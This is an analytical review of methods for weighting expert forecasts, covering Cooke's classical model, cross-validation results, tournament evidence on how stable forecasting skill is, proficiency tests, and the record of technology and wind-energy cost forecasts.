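In Cooke's example, one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another thinks 20%. Each expert's weight depends on how well their probability fits the tosses. With five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weights, and the combined chance of heads is 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's. The combined chance of heads rises to 68%, which gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head likewise gives the missing head a 32% chance. Over all ten tosses, these forecasts give the actual results about a hundredth of the probability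 that the 50% forecast does.

The bias is real, but it is large only because holding back a single question can change the weights so much. Lin and Cheng's results have another problem, because Colson and Cooke found large differences between these results and the figures in the original studies.

Splitting the calibration questions in half causes a different bias. In 2008 Cooke did this for 13 studies with at least 16 calibration questions each, using each half to set weights for the other. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He later pointed out that if an expert has a fixed number of good answers, having more of them in the half used to set the weights leaves fewer in the half used to test them. This could hide a real advantage of performance weights, though Cooke had not measured the effect in real data.

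Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani tried every possible split of the calibration questions into one set for weighting the experts and another for testing the weights, rather than choosing a single split. A study with ten questions has 1,022 possible splits, and one with 17 has 131,070. Performance weights did better on average than equal weights in 45 of the 62 studies, and overall their combined score was more than twice as high.

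They were mainly interested in the number of calibration questions. When the weights were based on only a few questions, scores on those questions did not predict scores on the full set, but performance weights still tended to beat equal weights. The advantage shrank when the weights were based on very many questions, although few studies had enough questions to test this properly. Cooke concluded that a study might need fewer calibration questions than usual, if they still covered the subject. He also recommended using less than half of the questions to set the weights and keeping at least eight to test them.

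Four years later, Colson and Cooke recommended almost the opposite, with 80% of the questions used to set the weights, because weights based on a few questions vary wildly. When they ran a corrected version of Eggstaff's program on their 33 studies, the results depended on how they split the questions.

| Share of questions used to set the weights | Wins for performance weights, out of 33 | Chance of at least that many wins if neither method were better | Average ratio of combined scores |
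|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 24% | 1.25 |
| 40% | 20 | 15% | 1.26 |
| 60% | 24 | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| 80% | 26 | 0.1% | 1.44 |
| All splits together | 23 | 1.8% | 1.32 |

Under Cooke's earlier advice, a study with ten questions would use two of them, or 20%, to set the weights. At that share, the number of wins could easily be due to chance. A share of 80% has the advantage that its weights are closest to those a real study would use. But Colson and Cooke proposed that share in the same paper that reported the results, and it rarely leaves more than three questions for testing the weights. It also has some of the bias Cooke found when holding back one question at a time, so it may understate the advantage of performance weights.

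Even the most favourable row has an average ratio of only 1.44, compared with 3.4 when the weights were set and tested on the same questions, so most of the apparent advantage disappeared on new questions. But the evidence that some advantage remains is fairly strong. Colson and Cooke combined their all-splits results with those from 40 of Eggstaff's studies that did not overlap with theirs, and performance weights beat equal weights in 54 of the 73 studies.

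*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later extended the 80% test to 49 studies, including the same 33. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of them, with an average ratio of 1.63. If neither method were better, the chance of so many wins would be less than one in a million. Cooke wrote or co-wrote most of the tests that favour his method, but the data are public, so other researchers can check the results.

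### Narrower ranges, not better calibration

Performance weights score higher than equal weights on information but lower on calibration, which the combined score does not show. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, performance weights had about twice the information score of equal weights but 75% of the calibration score. In the larger set of 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss of calibration modest, since doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% ranges.

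The penalty may be larger than it looks, because a two-question test barely lowers the score for ranges that are too narrow. Under the classical model's formula, a forecast whose 90% ranges contain both true values scores 0.94 if the values fall on opposite sides of the median and 0.36 if they fall on the same side. If one value falls outside its range, the forecast still scores 0.19. Over ten questions, frequent misses can reduce the score by a factor of several hundred.

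On two questions, a perfectly calibrated forecast would average 0.56. A forecast would average 0.43 if its 90% ranges contained the true value only about 74% of the time, with true values equally likely to fall above or below the median. The comparison is rough because the real tests varied in length and forecasts can also lose points for medians that are consistently too high or too low. Still, it suggests that performance weights made combined forecasts noticeably overconfident on new questions, while equal weights left them close to calibrated. For a decision that depends on rare extremes, such as how high to build a flood barrier, equal weights might be the safer choice despite their lower combined score.

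Cross-validation cannot precisely measure the difference between performance weights and equal weights. Cooke simulated tests with five questions each and compared perfectly calibrated forecasts with ones whose 90% ranges contained the truth 80% of the time. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 75 studies. He noted that the calibration scores of performance weights and equal weights typically lie between the scores of these two kinds of forecast.

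The advantage also varies greatly between panels. At the 80% split, the ratio of performance weights' combined score to that of equal weights in Colson and Cooke's studies ranged from 0.44, in a study of surgical procedures, to 7.5, in a study of errors by flight crews. Results on the questions used to set the weights poorly predicted results on held-back questions. In the surgical study, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the questions that set the weights but lower on the held-back ones. The opposite happened in the study of child health insurance grants.

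The quality of the best expert was the best predictor of how well performance weights did against equal weights. Across the 49 studies, the average ratio was 2.1 when the best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, and 1.2 otherwise. The numbers of experts and calibration questions mattered less. Cooke saw a similar pattern when he used only one or two questions to set the weights and scored the result on the full set. In a study of childhood obesity, performance weights beat equal weights with 48 of the 55 possible choices of questions. In a study of surgery for childbirth injuries, where all eight experts had scored poorly, they did so with only 21 of 55. Performance weights seem to help when at least one expert on the panel scores well, but organisers cannot know this before they run the test.

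A good average result also doesn't mean that a particular set of weights is right. The 2018 study of ice sheets had 16 calibration questions, and there are 560 ways to choose 13 of them to set the weights. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight under at least one choice, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues concluded that cross-validation supports the general method but not the specific weights in any study.

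### Best guesses

Many readers of a survey want a single best guess instead of a range. The classical model doesn't reward experts for having medians close to the truth, but its weights might still improve the combined median. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), a draft of their 2020 paper, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested this on the calibration questions from the 49 studies. Their baseline was the simplest method, an equally weighted average of the experts' medians.

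They reported that averaging the medians with performance weights improved on this baseline by 43%. Averaging the experts' full distributions and then taking the median improved on it by 29% with equal weights and 58% with performance weights. In the published paper, these last two figures are 46% and 65%.

These percentages exaggerate the benefit of weighting. The 65% means that the baseline's typical error was 1.65 times the error with performance weights, so the error fell by 39%. Most of this reduction came from averaging distributions instead of medians, which requires no calibration questions. Compared with equally weighted distributions, performance weights reduced the typical error by only about 12%. Neither paper describes holding back any questions for this comparison, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

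The method of averaging can greatly affect the result. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, but when the researchers averaged the experts' probability distributions and took the median of the result, it was close to 200 with either equal weights or weights based on test scores.

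Eggstaff and his co-authors compared best guesses on held-back questions. The median from performance weights was closer to the truth than the median from equal weights in 74% of 75 million predictions. This is weaker evidence than the number of predictions suggests, because the same questions appear in a huge number of splits. One study with 22 questions, the most in their data, produces about 46 million predictions when every split is tried. The result may therefore depend mainly on a few panels with many questions.

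Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in experts' best guesses appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare. His simulations show that averages of such numbers may not stabilize as the sample grows, so adding more experts to a survey might not make a simple average more reliable.

### Do the experts really differ?

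Some critics doubt that the test scores measure much skill. Bolger and Rowe questioned the benefits of unequal weights in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015). Kevin Wilson in 2017, and Robert Winkler and colleagues in 2018, raised the concern that differences in experts' scores might not last. An expert might score badly because of tiredness, distraction or an unlucky choice of questions. If that explained all the differences, weights based on the scores would reflect luck rather than skill.

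Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, tested the idea that experts' scores differ only because of luck, which they call the random expert hypothesis. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, so that every invented expert had a random mixture of real people's answers. If the hypothesis is true, the real panel's scores should look much like those of the shuffled panels. If some people are consistently better than others, shuffling will mix their good answers with other people's bad ones, and the best and worst scores will become less extreme.

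They ran this test on 44 studies and found that the real panels differed from the shuffled ones by more than chance could explain. Cooke and colleagues then extended the test to 49 studies, shuffling each panel 1,000 times. In 42 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of most of its shuffled versions. In 20, it was higher than that of at least 95% of the shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would produce only two or three such cases. The difference tended to be clearer for panels with more calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the random expert hypothesis might still be true of about a fifth of the panels.

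This is good evidence that luck on individual questions does not explain all the differences. Marti and colleagues also want to exclude random influences such as good and bad days, but the shuffling test cannot do that. A tired expert may do badly on the whole questionnaire, which would look the same in the test as a lasting lack of skill. Telling the two apart would require testing the same people again on another day.

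Cooke and colleagues also argue that rejecting the random expert hypothesis means rejecting equal weights, but equal weights can still be the better choice if the hypothesis is false. Experts can differ in skill even if ten questions are too few to measure the differences well, and badly measured weights can produce worse forecasts than equal weights. In Calleo's simulations, for instance, the optimised cut-off brought little or no gain on new questions.

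Cooke and Goossens are less strict in their advice to analysts. They see no scientific objection to equal weights if the client prefers them and the resulting forecast has acceptable calibration. Analysts still need calibration questions, if only to check the combined forecast.

### A test on the Great Barrier Reef

*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) gives a detailed example from ecology, whereas the early Delft collection consists mostly of engineering studies. The researchers asked 58 volunteer experts 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. The experts worked by email in eight groups. They gave private estimates, discussed one another's answers, and then gave final estimates in private.

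Only 23 of the 58 had calibration scores above 0.05. The typical group had a combined score of 0.41 with equal weights, 0.50 with optimised weights fixed across questions, and 0.60 with optimised weights that varied by question. All three methods had the same median calibration score, 0.36. As in the Delft studies, the gain came from narrower ranges. Optimised weights did not reliably improve the best guesses, and in some groups the combined guess was less accurate than the median individual's.

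Very slightly adjusting the true answers to two questions made more difference to calibration than the choice of weights did. Both answers were zero, which the model counted as a miss even when an expert's range began at almost zero. After Hemming and colleagues made this adjustment, the median calibration score rose above 0.53 with both equal and performance weights.

They concluded that performance weights can improve forecasts but are not guaranteed to. They meant this as a caution and had not observed the weights failing, since they tested them only on the questions used to set them. A test on new questions would probably have shown a smaller gain. They also struggled to write questions about the reef that could be answered within three to six months, even though the reef is heavily monitored.

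### What the panels were about

The 49 studies since 2006 cover subjects such as volcanoes, air-traffic control, invasive fish, antibiotic resistance and food prices after Brexit. None of the subjects Cooke and colleagues list is when a new technology will arrive. A few studies did concern the future, including sea-level rise and Mexico's emissions, but a study of the distant future can still use calibration questions about the present or the past.

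The calibration questions that Cooke and Goossens describe in detail did not look far ahead. Experts on radioactive fallout estimated particle settling speeds that had already been measured. Flood experts judged how well predictions had matched measured water levels about two metres above a baseline, while the target questions concerned levels more than 3.5 metres above it. Option traders forecast the Amsterdam stock exchange's opening level the evening before. They were very well calibrated, but their forecasts were no better than one based on historical averages.

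Most of these studies also used smaller and more closely supervised groups than an ordinary survey does. The experts usually had some training and an individual interview, and a typical study took between one and three months of an analyst's time. Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by sending a questionnaire to a large number of experts.

An early study of space debris shows how hard it can be to find suitable calibration questions for long-run forecasts. Experts forecast the flow of debris over the next ten years. For calibration, they estimated how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. They assumed the number had grown steadily, but it had gone up and down almost at random. Cooke and Goossens judged the calibration questions unsuccessful because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply.

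## Is forecasting skill stable enough for a short test to find?

Forecasting skill is fairly stable over a few months but less so from one year to the next. In tournaments about world events, people who did well on one set of questions tended to do well on others. Weighting forecasters by their past scores can therefore help, but only to the extent that the scores reflect lasting skill. Tests that take about an hour can identify weak forecasters well but are less good at identifying the very best.

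### Evidence from tournaments

Studies with the classical model rarely show whether skill lasts, because most of the experts answered a single questionnaire. In forecasting tournaments, the same people predict dozens of events over months or years. The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament launched in 2011 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The tournament had 481 questions over four seasons, mostly about politics and economics, and the typical question stayed open for 81 days. After each season, the team invited the most accurate 2% of forecasters to continue as superforecasters.

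According to *Book Review* (2016), a summary of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second. The correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But superforecasters worked in teams together after they were selected, so their later scores may partly reflect their teammates' help.

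Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, avoided this problem by analysing 515 people in the project who forecast alone. They randomly divided each person's questions into two halves, and the correlation between the scores on the two halves was 0.74. Skill looked less stable over time. The correlation between final rankings was 0.37 for the second and third seasons and 0.44 for the third and fourth. In the project's prediction markets, where people traded on the outcomes and were ranked by their earnings, the same correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18.

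If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.74 means that when two forecasters are picked at random, the one who did better on one half of the questions has about a 77% chance of doing better on the other half. With a correlation of 0.45, roughly the figure between seasons, the chance is 65%. At that correlation, the average member of the top 2% in one season would be expected to finish around the 86th percentile in the next.

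Part of the drop between seasons probably comes from changes in effort. Random halves contain questions from the same months, so someone working hard will do well on both, but that person may lose interest by the following year. Forecasters also received the median score in the rankings for any question they skipped, so their rank could shift if they answered more or fewer questions.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two groups from a later IARPA tournament. In 2018, 326 volunteers chose among 188 questions and answered an average of 14 each. In 2019, 547 paid workers answered an average of 55 out of 398 questions. The correlation between scores on the first and second halves of the questions was 0.36 for the volunteers and 0.54 for the paid workers.

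### How many answers separate skill from luck

These correlations depend on how many questions people answered, because luck matters less in a longer test. Psychologists estimate the effect of length with the Spearman–Brown formula. If the correlation between two tests of the same length is r, then for tests k times as long it should be:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The forecasters in the Good Judgment analysis had about 21 questions in each half, the volunteers seven and the paid workers 27. Applying the formula to each group gives these estimates of the correlation between two tests of equal length:

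| Questions answered in each test | Good Judgment Project | Volunteers, 2018 | Paid workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The estimates are rough because some people answered far more questions than others. They suggest that scores on ten questions, the usual number in studies with the classical model, reflect some skill but also a lot of luck, and that a reliable ranking takes somewhere between 50 and 100 questions. This fits the Good Judgment Project's practice of choosing superforecasters by their results on more than 100 questions. But skill or effort can still change after a longer test, and the correlations between seasons were low even though each season had that many questions.

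An organiser who can't wait for so many answers could start with psychological tests. Before the tournament, Himmelstein and colleagues gave the volunteers a set of tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge that took 51 minutes on average. Together with age, gender and education, the results explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. For the paid workers, a much shorter set explained 11%.

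Once 20 of the tournament's questions had resolved, a forecaster's record predicted later accuracy better than all the psychological tests combined. For the volunteers, the most useful part of the record at that stage was the number of forecasts they had made. People who often revised their forecasts tended to be more accurate. Past accuracy became the best single predictor only after about 40 questions, and even then the evidence was thin. On a statistical check that penalises complicated models, the case for including past performance became clear only from about 60 questions.

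After the tournament had settled 80 questions, past performance, traits and demographics together explained between 34% and 57% of the differences in accuracy among the volunteers, depending on how the researchers measured past accuracy. The highest figure came from item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives more weight to questions that separate strong and weak performers. For the paid workers, the same method explained 35% after 80 settled questions and 53% after 200. Most people had answered only some of the settled questions.

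Himmelstein and colleagues also used their predictions of each person's accuracy to weight forecasts on new questions. Every set of weights beat equal weights in both tournaments, but the gains were small, ranging from 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations of the accuracy score among the volunteers. Adding the best measure of past accuracy to the psychological tests improved the volunteers' combined forecast by only 0.02 standard deviations, though past accuracy helped more among the paid workers. So a measure can predict individual accuracy fairly well without greatly improving the combined forecast, because averaging already cancels many individual errors.

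### Rewarding people who improve the crowd

If the aim is a better combined forecast, an analyst can score each person by their effect on it. David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed such a measure in 2015:

contribution = crowd's Brier score without the forecaster − crowd's Brier score with the forecaster

The analyst averages this difference over past questions. Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive contribution means the forecaster improved the crowd's answer. Budescu and Chen gave weight only to people with positive contributions, in proportion to the size of each person's contribution.

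Atanasov and Himmelstein explain the appeal with a crowd of 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom make identical forecasts. The other forecaster may know something useful, but the 19 identical forecasts outweigh it. In an invented example with ten questions, six of the events happen. The 19 always answer 30%, and the twentieth always answers 90%. All 20 have a Brier score of 0.33 and the same calibration error, since each is 30 percentage points away from the true frequency of 60%.

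| Who is in the crowd | Combined forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All 20, equally weighted | 33% | 0.313 |
| Everyone except the twentieth forecaster | 30% | 0.330 |
| Everyone except one of the 19 | 33.2% | 0.312 |
| Only the twentieth forecaster | 90% | 0.330 |
| Half the weight on the 19, half on the twentieth | 60% | 0.240 |

Weights based on calibration alone would treat everyone the same. The twentieth forecaster's contribution score is 0.017, which correctly marks them as valuable, while each of the other 19 slightly harms the crowd's forecast. But Budescu and Chen give weight only to positive contributors, so in this extreme case the twentieth forecaster would get all of the weight, and the combined forecast would be no better than any individual's. Balancing the two opinions would give the best result. In more varied crowds, Budescu and Chen found that their weights did better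 than both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy.

Contribution scores also encourage exaggeration. If the twentieth forecaster believed an event had a 60% chance, they would do best to say 100%, since this would pull the average closest to 60%. The Brier score, by contrast, rewards an individual for stating 60%. Contributions also depend on who else is in the crowd, so someone with a unique insight on one panel could be redundant on another.

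Other evidence also suggests that calibration alone is a poor basis for weights. Using the Good Judgment data, Atanasov and Himmelstein compared forecasters' skills on one half of their questions with their overall accuracy on the other half. The correlation was 0.57 for discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and 0.36 for calibration. Most of these forecasters were reasonably well calibrated, and the best stood out by their discrimination. Calibration might matter more on the classical model's panels, where most experts are overconfident.

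Political quizzes come closer to testing calibration questions. The volunteers in the 2018 tournament answered 50 true-or-false questions about world affairs and stated their confidence in each answer. The correlation between overconfidence on these quizzes and later forecasting error was only about 0.15, and it was about the same for the paid workers, who took a 15-question version. In the Good Judgment Project's first two seasons, the number of correct quiz answers predicted forecasting accuracy at least as well as calibration did. This isn't a full test of Roger Cooke's method, which uses ranges and questions closer to the experts' work. The quizzes were also poor measures, and the paid workers' answers were so inconsistent that their quiz hardly measured a common ability.

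### A one-hour test

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a test meant to find good forecasters without running a tournament. It combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Some tasks measure general intelligence, while others measure skills more specific to forecasting, such as using base rates and revising a probability when new evidence arrives. These specific skills helped predict accuracy even after the researchers accounted for general intelligence.

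The forecasting questions in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, ask about numbers that change over time, in subjects such as finance, politics, technology and energy. People give five quantiles for each number. The scoring divides the error by how much the number has varied in the past, so a petrol price and an unemployment rate can count equally. The test takes an hour to complete, but it takes a month or more to learn all the outcomes.

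The researchers began with a pilot study of 170 people recruited on Facebook, then tested 1,194 people in seven weekly sessions. Participants made some of the same forecasts in the first and last sessions, roughly ten weeks and one month before the answers were due. The researchers used forecasts from the sessions in between to predict accuracy in the first and last sessions.

In the latest version of the paper, the test explains 75% of the variance in accuracy between people. In an earlier version, the figure was just over 60%, or about 40% from the reasoning tasks alone. These figures describe how well the test predicts who will be more accurate than whom, not how much of anyone's error it removes or what share of events high scorers can foresee. The test and the forecasts used to measure accuracy also involved much the same people, kind of question and period of a few weeks.

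The figure would probably be lower among experts. A sample of the general public includes people who struggle with percentages, and these people are easy to tell apart from good forecasters. If a panel's test scores were only half as spread out, and the unexplained differences stayed the same size, the share of variance explained would fall from 75% to 43%.

The test is only moderately good at finding exceptional forecasters. An organiser who invited only people scoring above the 75th percentile would have turned away a third of the superforecasters who took it. The top 20% of participants forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, who had come from the top 2% of a tournament. This may be because short-run forecasts of published numbers leave the best forecasters little room to stand out, or because some of the superforecasters' advantage in geopolitics doesn't carry over to this kind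 of question.

### Reasoning tests alone

Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, used the same two groups of participants to study how well reasoning tests, which can be scored immediately, predict forecasting accuracy. The full set took about 103 minutes. Average test scores correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.70 in the pilot and about 0.67 in the main study. A 17-minute selection of the tests still reached 0.61 in the pilot, and a 38-minute selection reached 0.67.

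Merkle and colleagues then designed an adaptive version, which chooses each test according to how well the person has done so far. Everyone starts with the test that reveals most about an average forecaster. After each test, the program estimates the person's ability and picks the remaining test that should reveal most about someone at that level. It can also account for how long each test takes. The researchers simulated this procedure with the results of 146 people who had completed every test in the pilot.

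Scores on the first test alone correlated above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. That test measures denominator neglect, the tendency to be misled by large numbers in a ratio, such as preferring a 9-in-100 chance of winning to a 1-in-10 chance. Predictions of accuracy improved little after about an hour of testing. The adaptive program gave most people the tests in nearly the same order, so a fixed list would work almost as well. The tests also measured low ability more precisely than high ability, which limits their use on a panel of AI researchers who may all find them easy.

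These correlations are much higher than those from tournaments. In the Good Judgment Project, a combined intelligence score correlated at only 0.27 with accuracy. The gap could reflect a wider range of ability among the Facebook recruits, but the tasks also differed. Forecasting a series of numbers in one sitting is closer to a reasoning test, while tournament forecasters could choose their questions and spend weeks following the news, which gave persistence more chance to matter.

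Another quick test checks whether a person's probabilities contradict each other. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduced the Coherence Forecasting Scale, which tests whether people follow the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. In three tournaments, people with higher scores were more accurate, and the scale predicted accuracy better than any other psychological or demographic measure in the study.

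Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a sample of 75 forecasters in which scores on a coherence scale correlated with accuracy at 0.50 for an 18-question version and 0.39 for a nine-question version. The scale overlaps with other tests of reasoning, so an organiser who used several of them would gain less than their separate correlations suggest. Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. One forecaster could give AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 and another a 10% chance, and both would be coherent if each one's probabilities of arrival and non-arrival added up to 100%.

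### Scoring people against the crowd

Intersubjective scoring compares a person's forecasts with other people's instead of with the outcome. The simplest version, the proxy score, is the squared gap between the person's probability and the crowd's combined probability. It works because a crowd's average is usually more accurate than most of its members, so people close to the average tend to be close to the truth.

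If the crowd's probability is correct, a person's expected Brier score is their proxy score plus an amount that is the same for everyone who answers the question. Ranking people by proxy score therefore also ranks them by expected accuracy, and an organiser can do this as soon as the forecasts arrive.

Evidence from short-run questions is encouraging. In the Good Judgment data, the correlation between a person's proxy scores on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half was 0.60. It was still 0.52 when Atanasov and Himmelstein used only the person's first forecast on each question. They also cite a separate analysis of the project, which compared pairs of forecasters. The one with the better proxy score on 30 questions was more accurate on new questions about 65% of the time. A smaller study, of 175 people and 11 events, found a correlation of about 0.44 between proxy scores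 and accuracy on new questions. Proxy scores in that study were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones.

Proxy scoring fails when the crowd is wrong. Suppose the crowd puts an event at 20% when its true chance is 60%. A forecaster who says 25% gets a proxy score of 0.0025 (lower is better), while one who correctly says 60% gets 0.16. Their expected Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.24, so the proxy score ranks them in the wrong order. Asking more people won't help if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Weights based on proxy scores would then push the combined forecast further towards the majority view.

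Several variations are meant to reduce this weakness. Surrogate scoring estimates the crowd's bias and adjusts for it. In reciprocal scoring, people predict the consensus of a separate group, which may consist of forecasters with good records. This gives a better standard if the group is better informed, but any mistakes the group makes carry over into the scores. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, people give their own answer and estimate what others will say, and the method favours answers that turn out more popular than people expected. It can reveal a correct minority opinion when the people who hold it know that most others disagree.

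Atanasov and Himmelstein expect intersubjective measures to be the most useful kind in a tournament about existential risk, where some questions would take up to a century to settle. That is their judgment of what organisers could do without outcomes, and their data can't confirm it. Long-run questions also give a crowd the least chance to discover that it is wrong.

### Which measure predicts accuracy best

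The Good Judgment data allow the fairest comparison, because Atanasov and Himmelstein applied many measures to the same group of forecasters. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with accuracy. When a measure was based on forecasts, they calculated it from half of each person's questions and calculated accuracy from the other half.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
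| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 |
| Making small revisions instead of large ones | 0.45 |
| Calibration | 0.36 |
| Revising forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Past accuracy is the best single predictor, but the others still add information. Even with scores on dozens of earlier questions, the researchers predicted accuracy better when they also considered how close people's first forecasts on the new questions were to the crowd's. People who made small revisions and confident first forecasts also tended to do better than would be predicted from their past scores alone. The Forecasting Proficiency Test's 75% corresponds to a higher correlation, about 0.87, but it comes from different people and questions, and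 the test includes real forecasts.

Most of this evidence concerns politics and economics over a few weeks or months. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied forecasters in the tournament that produced the superforecasters. Questions in the later IARPA tournament stayed open for an average of 68 days in 2018 and 87 days in 2019.

Skill carries over only partly from one subject to another. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, calibration inside an expert's speciality had a correlation of 0.39 with calibration outside it, and the correlation for discrimination was 0.31. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the evidence from outside geopolitics and economics as relatively thin. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts were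 about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, up to three years after the forecasts.

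## How accurate are experts' technology forecasts, and does testing the experts help?

Experts have been better at predicting whether a technology will arrive than when. Most of their long-range dates have been wrong, and their forecasts of energy costs in the 2010s were mostly too high, with ranges that were too narrow. Calibration questions could expose this overconfidence, but they are hard to write for new technologies. Weighting experts by their answers also helps little when nearly everyone on a panel makes the same mistake.

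### Whether and when

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) compared forecasts with what later happened. A forecast counted as successful if the event came within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 could be off by up to three years. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did, even though the rule allowed longer forecasts more years of error.

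Fye and colleagues examined nine features, and only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate dates. Experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. The errors were as likely to be early as late, so adding a few years to every date would not have corrected them.

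Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable result. They collected 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior army scientists rated the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". The average rating was 0.76.

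This figure is compatible with the 14% because the two studies measured different things. Kott and Perconti accepted a forecast if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if only as a fully tested prototype. Suppose a 1996 forecast said that armies would have a certain drone in 2020, and the drone appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, but it would fail under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, which for a 24-year horizon would require the drone to appear between about 2013 and 2027.

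A list of safe predictions could also do well on the army scientists' scale. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that arrived unpredicted, which they consider the study's most serious limitation. They also turned guarded statements, such as a claim that a weapon might be possible if research went well, into plain predictions, so the ratings can't show whether the original forecasters were calibrated.

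Other reviews show how much success rates depend on the test. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked which of 40 breakthroughs predicted by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had reached $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. It compared these predictions with Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 forecasts about the year 2000.

| Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
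|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | Event close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| More than 10 years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | Event close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Military technology in 2020 | Technology exists by 2020 | Average rating of 0.76 |
| Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000 | Reviewers judged the forecast successful | Over 40% |
| Mental health care in 2011, forecast in 1981 | Development happened or not, as predicted | 13 of 18 |
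| *Technology Review* breakthroughs | Sales above $10 billion | 4 of 40 |

The forecasts about mental health care did better than guesswork, though not overwhelmingly. Someone tossing a coin for each of the 18 would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

Forecasts about computing have generally been more accurate than those about machinery. In the military study, forecasts about sensors, communications and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Kahn and Wiener were right about 80% of the time on computers and communications, but less than half the time in other fields. Albright, who analysed their forecasts in 2002, suggested that computers were easier to predict because they were already improving steadily by 1967.

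Contradictory forecasts explain part of the gap in the military study. The category with the lowest average, 0.50, covered weapons fired at visible targets. Its nine forecasts included two contradictory pairs, and at most one forecast in each pair could be right. For example, one author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while another expected no such guns on ground or air vehicles.

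### Energy costs

Energy surveys allow a stricter test because they usually ask experts for probabilities. In 2015, Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, surveyed 163 wind specialists about onshore turbines and two kinds of offshore turbine. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* reports median forecasts that costs would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030 and by 35% to 41% by 2050. The experts saw only a 10% chance that costs would fall by more than 40% by 2030.

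Costs fell much faster than that. Berkeley Lab's *Experts' predictions for future wind energy costs drop significantly* (2021) summarises a follow-up survey in which 140 experts expected future costs to be half those predicted in the first survey. The first survey at least estimated the uncertainty, whereas most other forecasts of wind costs gave only a single figure, as Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* points out.

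The second group expected costs to fall by 37% to 49% by 2050, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021). This is only slightly more than the 35% to 41% in the first survey, but from a much lower starting point. The second group accepted that wind power was cheaper than the first group had predicted, but didn't expect future progress to be much faster.

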